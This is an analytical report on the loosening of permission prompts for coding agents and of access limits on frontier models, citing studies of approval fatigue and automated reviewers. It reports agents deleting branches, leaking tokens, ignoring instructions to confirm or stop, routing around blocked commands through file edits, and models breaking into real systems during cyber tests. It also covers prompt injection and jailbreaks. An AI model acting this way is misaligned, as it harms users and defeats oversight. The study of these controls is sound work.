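GitHub Copilot launched in 2021 as a code-completion tool. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and added them only if the programmer accepted. An agent is given a goal, then edits files, runs commands, reads the results and continues working. Copilot gained an "agent mode" that could do this across a whole project, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *Quick Tip for Faster Vibe Coding with Agentic AI in VS Code* (2025). Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also appeared in 2025.

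A single command can delete a folder, publish a private file or change a live database. Coding agents therefore raised s, the damage from a failure in the harm formula, and their makers compensated with supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes Claude Code's original rule, under which it could only read files by default and the user had to approve each edit and command. Codex relied more on a sandbox, a closed-off area enforced by the operating system. By default, it works in the current project folder without internet access, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

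| Product | Original or standard setting | Settings that remove most prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | asks before each file edit and command | auto mode (a second model reviews actions); bypass permissions (almost no checks) |
| Codex | works in a sandbox and asks before leaving it | Auto-review (a second model reviews requests to leave); Full Access (no sandbox) |
| Copilot in the VS Code editor | asks before many commands | Bypass Approvals; Autopilot (the agent approves its own actions) |

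Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes accidents recorded in the company's internal log. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared code repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in a third, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these accidents to overeagerness, meaning the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

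Telling an agent to ask first can't replace a permission prompt that the software enforces, because the agent can ignore the instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and did not stop when she told it to.

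### Users loosened the limits first

The approval prompts were tiresome, and one Copilot user complained that clicking "Continue" felt like a full-time job. In Visual Studio Magazine's *Hands On with VS Code 1.111 Autopilot Preview* (2026), Copilot's standard setting stopped the agent for approval nine times in one test and 13 in another. The companies gave users ways to skip the prompts. GitHub (2026), for example, let Copilot users turn on automatic approval for everything by typing "/yolo" into the chat box.

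Anthropic measured how users' habits change in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of millions of interactions. Newer Claude Code users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn is everything the agent does between a user's message and its next stop.)

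Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to watching and intervening. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). These interruptions steer the work towards a better result, but they don't show that the person would notice a dangerous command, and a deletion may finish before anyone can react. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, so the trend may partly reflect who stayed.

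By the summer, many users had loosened the restrictions on their coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that as of June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these users had a very broad rule, such as one allowing any command that begins with "python", which lets the agent run almost anything by putting it in a Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI's researchers found the same habit among a sizable minority of the company's own staff.

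Users who still saw the prompts approved 97% of them, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in a person's attention as requests accumulate. But a high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 were dangerous. The automated reviewer in Codex approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented before starting work, which suggests that they read some requests carefully, though people may also reject a harmless plan because they want a different design.

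Other evidence supports the fatigue explanation more directly. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, probably including some of the same cases, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

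The modelling study *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking people to approve more actions can make them less safe. Suppose a person catches 5% of dangerous commands when the agent asks about every command, and 17% of the dangerous ones they are shown when it asks only about the riskiest tenth. If that tenth contains 70% of the dangerous commands, the person catches 0.7 × 17%, or about 12%, of all dangerous commands. This is more than double the rate when the agent asks about everything, but it is still poor.

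### Could the agents handle more?

In its February study, Anthropic also claimed that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which it called a "deployment overhang". One piece of evidence was that the longest turns were getting longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic inferred that it came partly from people learning to use abilities the models already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

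Anthropic also compared the longest turns with a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR measures how hard a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. An agent with a 50% success rate is useful if a failure means throwing away a draft, but not if it means restoring a live database.

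None of this measures harm. A company could establish the claim by randomly assigning similar real tasks to close or loose supervision, then counting the tasks completed and the damage done, including damage discovered weeks later. It would have to report results separately for work that is easy to undo and work that isn't.

It would also need to separate the agent's ability from the user's. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Users who seemed to be novices at the task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users with intermediate or greater expertise. Part of the good record is therefore due to the person directing the agent. The overhang may well exist, especially for routine coding, but the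 study showed only that people had been granting more autonomy and that, inside Anthropic, tasks were going better.

### A second model takes over the approvals

Anthropic launched auto mode as an option in March 2026. The agent can read and search files without going through the automated reviewer. It can also edit files inside the project folder without review, because programmers usually keep a history there that lets them reverse a change. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the reviewer before they run.

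The reviewer works in two steps. First, a quick filter, tuned to flag actions when in doubt, gives a yes-or-no answer, and most actions pass. If the filter flags an action, the model reasons about it more carefully before deciding. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the files or web pages the agent has read, because an attacker might have planted instructions there (prompt injection).

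If the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI released a similar reviewer for Codex in April. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720, and only three of the seven refusals ended with a question to the user. OpenAI calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

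Auto-review remained optional in Codex, but Anthropic began making auto mode the default. From August 14, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, as Hall (2026) reported that day in *PSA*. In late October, Anthropic began making it the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. By late November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code's interactive terminal and VS Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations using the configuration for US health-privacy law.

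Auto mode was stricter for some users than their previous setup, because it ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run anything. But users who had already chosen another default, including bypassing all checks, kept it unless they agreed to switch. So the change mainly affected people who had never altered the setting and were still seeing prompts.

### The test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's main evidence for the August change is an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command.

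The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also got worse with time, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain most of the misses early in a session. Testers may not have recognised the danger, or may not have cared much because their own files were not at risk. A developer who could lose a week's work has a stronger reason to read the prompt.

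People can do much better in other conditions. Yan asked adults from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. The 34 people who reviewed every action themselves blocked these seven actions 59.6% of the time. Another 44 used an automated reviewer that passed all seven on to them, and they blocked 53.9%. The prompts described each action in plain language, and people responded to what they could understand. In the first group, only seven of the 34 allowed the assistant to post publicly that the user was travelling, but 30 allowed an unrequested call to the airport.

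Yan's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because buying unrequested travel insurance is a different kind of mistake from running a destructive command. Overreach was also common in Yan's simulation, which probably kept people alert, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one bad command among many harmless ones. Still, the comparison shows that the 13.6% figure applies to people using a particular kind of prompt and is not a general limit on human oversight.

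### Real sessions and outside tests

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

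These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the system flags each kind. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions and 63 of them involved serious harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Users also chose their own mode at that time, and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The figures are encouraging, but Anthropic would need to publish the flagging rates before anyone could use these shares to compare the modes' safety.

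The reviewer's own error rate varies enormously with the test:

| Test | What the reviewer faced | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Independent researchers, April 2026 | actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | clearly dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research, published August 2026 | artificial attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |

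The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the PR's history.

For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks to test this weakness. In each task, the user's aim was clear, but how far the agent was allowed to go was not. They checked 253 actions that changed something and found that auto mode let through 81% of the dangerous ones. More than a third of the actions were edits to project files, which the reviewer doesn't check, and agents often used such edits to get the same effect as a command. Among the actions it did check, the reviewer let through 70%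 of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tasks were so different. Anthropic has also changed the reviewer since then.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the reviewer. Apollo then retested it on those attacks and on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%.

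Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three newest Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against Codex with its own reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the same Claude models with permission checks bypassed, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. The ten attempts at each scenario are also far from independent. If each scenario counts as one observation, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the success rate of about 4%, compared with 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent.

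In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constantly clicking to approve commands, but he wants more independent confirmation about prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a malicious helper program. The command would look like an ordinary part of running the tests.

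### The average user or a careful one

In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved each action. It intended the tool for the first group, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the effort. In August, it compared auto mode with the average user instead. The two assessments can both be true, and the reviewer had improved in the meantime, but the new standard was also easier to meet.

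The average user is the right comparison for a default, since a default applies to everybody who doesn't change it. Utah's officials reasoned similarly when they compared Doctronic's software with busy clinics rather than an ideal doctor. But users may differ widely. If a tenth of them catch 95% of dangerous commands and the rest catch 5%, the average is 14%, almost exactly what Anthropic found. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone is equally inattentive. Auto mode would protect the careful tenth less well than their own review does, and they would have to notice the new default and reverse it.

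The careful user also knows things that the reviewer doesn't. A model may understand a complicated command better than most programmers do, but the user knows what they meant by "clean up". The clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment tested understanding of commands, while the tasks that Ji and colleagues wrote depended on knowing what the user meant. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

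Doing better than a tired person reading a bad prompt is also a low standard, because other designs are possible. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and five commercial agents, found that the commercial products often offer only two choices, constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users have little control over. A sandbox can remove most of the routine questions without relying on a model's judgement. Anthropic reported that its sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A product could then ask a person only about the few actions that are hard to undo, and explain them properly.

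Letting users set their own rules is less promising. Yan gave a third group four rules to set in advance, and they chose "ask me" 81% of the time. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach, more than either of the other groups.

Anthropic designed the comparison, chose the standard and sells the product. It has an interest in longer runs, and it reports that Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more code changes for review. This doesn't make the results false, and Anthropic gave the exact counts from its experiment, hired outside testers and had earlier published the unflattering 17%. But it also decided which commands counted as dangerous, and a different selection could change the 89% substantially, as the 81% miss rate shows. An outside group could repeat the experiment with a mix of obvious and ambiguous commands and with developers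 working on their own projects.

### Longer runs

A test of single commands doesn't measure how many commands people will let the agent run. By Anthropic's figures, people miss 86.4% of dangerous commands and auto mode misses 11%. Under the harm formula, auto mode lets through fewer dangerous commands in total unless people run nearly eight times as many commands with it. If attentive developers miss only half, and auto mode's reviewer misses 17%, that threshold falls to about three times as many. The 25% rise in output is well below both thresholds, but some companies now run agents overnight, so the number of commands could grow a lot.

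Blocked actions add a further risk, because the agent can try another way and give the reviewer another chance to make a mistake. If the reviewer misses 11% of dangerous attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. The real chance should be lower, because Claude Code tells the agent to find a safer path and not to work around the block.

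Other problems develop over many steps that each look acceptable. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the permitted folder but did more than the task required. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewer checks only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model hiding its intentions could act inside the sandbox without being reviewed, or make a request that looks harmless.

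Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. In February, Anthropic had described stopping to ask as an important kind of oversight, and found that Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A question like "do you mean the shared branches too?" would resolve the kind of ambiguity that the reviewer handles badly. Per-command tests can't measure what users lose when the agent asks fewer questions. A better test would compare whole projects done with and without auto mode and look for damage at the end.

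### Beyond code

Evidence about the wider use supported the August change, whatever its weaknesses, so the change was not simply scope creep. There was less evidence for the October change. Anthropic said it had used its findings to strengthen auto mode across its products, but that the published data were specifically about Claude Code. Outside coding, an agent may send a message or share a document, and there may be no project history to restore the old version from.

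The people supervising it will often be different too. Yan's participants had no software background and were judging everyday actions such as purchases and messages. When they approved each action themselves, they blocked about 60% of the overreach. If users of the other Claude apps do nearly as well, an automated reviewer has to beat a much higher figure than 13.6%.

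## Frontier models: limiting who gets access

AI companies have increasingly restricted who can use their strongest models. A developer usually gives access first to its own staff, then to selected partners, and finally to the public.

Limiting who gets access to a model differs from limiting what the model may do. A company that limits actions can give everyone the same model, train it to refuse some requests, and add a classifier, a second program that screens requests and answers for dangerous content. This works poorly in cybersecurity, because a firm testing its own server and a thief attacking it may type the same request. A company that vets its users can help the firm and refuse the thief.

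But vetted users' behavior is a poor guide to how everyone else will behave, as it was with the careful drivers Tesla chose to try FSD first. The main worry with frontier models is deliberate misuse, not accidents, so the evidence for a public release has to come from people who attack the safeguards.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI made staged release famous in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company feared that people would use it to fabricate news, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abuse. On February 14 it published samples and a paper but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model. It released only the smallest of four versions, then the others over nine months. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. More of them generally meant more convincing text.)

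| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Reason OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | a small model for researchers to experiment with |
| 355 million | May | much less risk than the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
| 774 million | August | research with partners, and talks with groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| 1.5 billion | November | only slightly more credible text, and no strong evidence of misuse |

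Between stages, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside researchers under legal agreements. A team at Cornell tested whether people believed the models' text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 on extremist writing and found that it could produce propaganda. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied how well software could detect the output, and others at the University of Oregon looked for bias.

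Cornell's volunteers gave text from the 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. Critics of restricted launches object to this kind of step-by-step comparison, because the total increase from the 355-million version, released in May, was more than four times the final one. The score also measured one reader's reaction to one text, though a spammer might care more about volume.

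OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company admitted was too low to rely on alone. If the model wrote 1% of 10,000 posts and the detector wrongly flagged 5% of the human ones, it would flag 95 model-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five of every six flags would be wrong.

Many researchers thought the restricted release was a mistake. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping the model, spreading fear and obstructing attempts to reproduce the work. Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient that the public had learned to distrust doctored photographs because Photoshop was widely available, and would learn to distrust generated text the same way.

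Others also built their own versions of the model. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he would release his replica, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. On August 22 two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-size model that they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They reasoned that anyone with bad intentions and a similar budget could do the same.

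OpenAI had listed the likelihood of replication among its criteria in May, so these efforts clearly weakened the case for waiting. OpenAI still held back the full model for another eleven weeks, although by then the restriction was more useful as practice than as protection. In November, it explained that it had kept to the plan partly to give the field a complete test case.

OpenAI released GPT-2 as downloadable files, so it couldn't see how people used each version or take it back. Companies now mostly run their strongest models on servers they control, where they can monitor customers and cut off their access.

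### Mythos goes to defenders first

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on the abilities and risks of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public, according to *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication. Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but its skill with software also made it very good at finding security flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* reports that the model had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers didn't know about.

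Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had anything comparable. The price was high, at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits.

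On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, from more than 15 countries and industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that each had to meet security requirements first, and that the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Those findings are good evidence that the model was useful to defenders, but they don't show that wider access was safe. The security requirements are more relevant to safety, because the easiest way for an attacker to reach Mythos might be through a careless partner.

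### OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. A week after the Mythos announcement, it expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered the most thoroughly vetted users GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company preferred objective criteria such as identity checks, which it hoped to automate. It also let government AI institutes in the US and Britain test the model.

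By May there were three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes:

| Level | Who gets it | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | everyone | standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | verified defenders | fewer refusals of defensive work, such as analysing malware |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | a limited group defending critical infrastructure | fewest refusals, with stronger verification and account controls |

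At the middle level, even verified defenders can't get help with stealing passwords or breaking into other people's systems. From June 1, individuals using the most permissive models had to protect their accounts against phishing. OpenAI also bars organisations from passing the access on to their customers, according to the programme's help page.

OpenAI expects to widen access as identity checks, limits on approved uses and misuse monitoring improve. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI attached no figures to them, so they are not yet an evidence gate. Identity checks deter some misuse by establishing who a customer is, but they don't show what the customer will do.

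OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-5.5-Cyber wasn't meant to be significantly more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. Vetted customers therefore mainly get permission to use skills that the public model already has behind its refusals. An unvetted user who finds a way past those refusals (a jailbreak) gets much of what the vetting was supposed to control.

### Fable 5: public, withdrawn, public again

Anthropic soon moved towards the same arrangement. On June 9 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for vetted partners, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive*. It built the Fable models to offer Mythos-level ability with safeguards that block or limit risky work.

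Only a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that no developer it knew of, itself included, yet had safeguards robust enough for general release. Testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, so the launch was not improvised, but the standard for release seems to have changed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the safeguards made the risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That standard becomes easier to meet each time a competitor releases a dangerous model.

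The statement cites thousands of hours of testing that had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. This is the right kind of evidence because it concerns people trying to misuse the model. But the public can quickly exceed that number of hours. If a service has 200 million users and one in 100,000 spends an hour a week looking for a way around the safeguards, together they spend 2,000 hours on it every week.

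On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone. It believed officials had learned of a narrow jailbreak, and said the technique had exposed only a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

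The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government (MeriTalk). A new classifier blocked the disputed technique in more than 99% of tests, American Companies reports. That addresses the specific complaint, but the tests don't measure resistance to undiscovered techniques. Attackers can also keep trying after a failed attempt, and Anthropic stores customer data for 30 days partly to detect and stop them earlier.

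By the release of Mythos 5.2, security teams and life scientists could apply for access through verification programmes, and the price had fallen by 68%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes it as the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2. Published scores also show how quickly a public model can overtake a restricted one. On a test of finding known software flaws, Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 78.3%, while Opus 5.5, a model for ordinary customers, scored 81.3% with its safeguards off. Those safeguards now matter a great deal, because the public model is at least as good at finding these flaws as the one Anthropic had restricted.

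### Staff use it first

Employees get a new model before any partner does, and sometimes nobody else ever gets it. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic's staff were heavily using an unreleased model for coding, agentic work and producing data, and that the company had no plans to release it.

Using a model only internally keeps it away from criminals and limits the number of users. But each failure can do more damage, since an agent working inside an AI laboratory may be able to reach valuable code or the systems that train its successors. Internal use can also speed up development of the next model, and a ban on outside customers doesn't prevent that.

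On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). It had also limited internal use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Separately, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay.

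The release pause is closer to an evidence gate than most earlier decisions were, because it ends when the filters improve and not on a fixed date. Its weakness is that Anthropic both sets the standard and decides whether the filters meet it.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Amodei wants a law that would require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The value of a waiting period depends on what testers do with the time and whether a bad result would extend it.

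Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that a 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by about two months. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the training delay would not slow progress much.

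### Confinement that wasn't there

In 2026 Anthropic found that some cybersecurity tests meant to keep its models off the internet had failed to do so. An outside partner had built the tests, and the models took them with their usual safeguards off. The testers told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and in four cases they broke into real organisations' systems.

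Nobody noticed the four cases when they happened. Anthropic disclosed three of them in July after searching about 141,000 records of tests. That search missed a group of records, and the company didn't find the fourth case, from January, until August. It then widened the search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The wider search is reassuring about how often this happened, but the delay is less so, since the models were being tested because of what they could do.

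Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended limits in ways that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)). The connection worked as planned, but the testers relied on the model to stay within the task.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both a failure of operational security and faults in the models' behaviour. Both explanations seem right. Better-behaved models would have stopped when they saw signs that the systems were real, and a simple check before each run could have shown that the connection was open. Without such a check, testers can't tell from a lack of incidents whether a barrier is working or missing.

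### Who gains from the head start

The best argument for staged access is that defenders need time. An attacker who finds a flaw first can do damage at once, but a defender has to confirm it, tell the software's maker, wait for a fix and get users to install it. In June Anthropic expected many rivals to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. That estimate may have been too long, since by August OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic's own exclusive period lasted only nine weeks, from Mythos Preview to the public launch of Fable 5.

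How much that time helps depends on how quickly flaws are repaired. Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying and fixing them. If partners find 10,000 flaws and the software's makers can fix 300 a week, they would fix 27% of them in nine weeks and 78% in six months. A longer restriction helps, but so does paying more people to write and check repairs, which would still help after a rival catches up.

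Critics object that a few companies decide who can defend themselves. The first Mythos partners included several of the richest firms in the world, among them Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and people will need such tools, but about 200 organisations had been admitted or selected by early June. Starting with these partners was defensible in an emergency, because a flaw in widely used software affects everyone who runs it, and Anthropic estimates that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. The restriction becomes harder to defend the longer it lasts, because large firms gain a security advantage over smaller competitors.

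OpenAI's open application process widens access, and its objection to central control has merit. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for Cyber program with new GPT 5.4 Cyber* points out that the programme competes directly with Anthropic's. Staged access gives governments power too. According to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026), Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a law that makes the process transparent and fair.

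Since GPT-2, people have suspected that restricted releases are a form of publicity, because calling a model "too dangerous to release" also implies that it is very good. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it reportedly filed to sell shares, and Nolan reports that its stock rose about 7% on the November announcement. Neither fact proves a motive, and a company can profit from a restriction that also protects people.

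The claim behind Mythos is at least easier to test than the one behind GPT-2, because a security flaw either exists or doesn't, and its repair usually leaves a public record. The most useful number would be the share of those 10,000 flaws for which the software's makers had released a fix and users had installed it by the day Fable 5 came out.

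## Why the limits were widened

The eight restricted launches differ in who loosened the limits and why, and in whether anyone had evidence about the wider use.

| Case | First limit | Step taken | Who decided | Main reason | What the evidence covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin-engine airliners | 60 minutes from an airport | 120 minutes, then 180 and more | FAA, at the industry's request | cheaper ocean routes | the new scope, after a first step based on judgement |
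| Tesla | driver watches; meant for highways | city streets, then taxis without a monitor | Tesla | selling more automation, then driverless rides | mostly the old scope |
| Level 3 cars | 60 km/h | legal limit of 130 km/h | national delegates at the UN | a product useful outside traffic jams | the new scope, through tests of each car but no service record |
| Waymo | part of the Phoenix area | more cities, then freeways | Waymo, with state approval in California | more paying riders | the new scope, through staff rides, but with few published freeway figures |
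| Robo-advice | preset portfolios, often with a human adviser | open-ended advice without an adviser | the firms | cost of advisers | little about the new scope |
| Utah prescriptions | doctor approves every renewal | review after dispatch, then sampling (planned) | the state | access to medicine | only the old scope so far |
| Claude Code | user approves each edit and command | a second model approves by default | users, then Anthropic | tiresome prompts, longer runs | the new scope for code, little for other apps |
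| Anthropic's Mythos-level models | vetted partners only | public release with safeguards | Anthropic | safeguards it judged good enough | the new scope, through attacks on the safeguards |

The reasons are partly inferred, since companies seldom announce that they are loosening a limit to save money. The table omits the 737 MAX's flight software because Boeing widened its limits before the plane carried any passengers.

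A regulator had to approve the wider scope in half of these cases, but the evidence in those cases was not always stronger. Anthropic ran an experiment with more than a thousand testers although no regulator required it, while the FAA raised its limit from 60 to 120 minutes largely on its engineers' judgement.

### The cost of the supervisor

Range's plan to eliminate its advisers is the clearest example of a company widening scope to save on labour. Doctronic has a similar incentive in Utah, where it charges $4 per renewal. If a doctor's time cost $150 an hour and each review took two minutes, a review would cost $5 and the company would lose money on every renewal. If doctors checked only one renewal in ten, the average review cost would fall to 50 cents per renewal. At costs close to these hypothetical ones, the business is viable only once doctors stop doing most of the reviews.

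Doctors were still approving every renewal seven months into the pilot, because the state decides when they can stop. Labour costs explain why a company wants to loosen a limit, but someone else may be able to refuse.

This explanation doesn't fit twin-engine airliners. Airlines need pilots however far the airplane is from an airport, and they saved money on fuel and engines instead. Betterment even added human planners, because some clients would pay for them.

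A company also has more reason to reduce supervision when it pays the supervisor. Tesla doesn't pay owners to watch the road, so it saved no wages when it stopped requiring hands on the wheel. It did employ the monitors in its Robotaxis, so each car without one is cheaper to run.

### Competition

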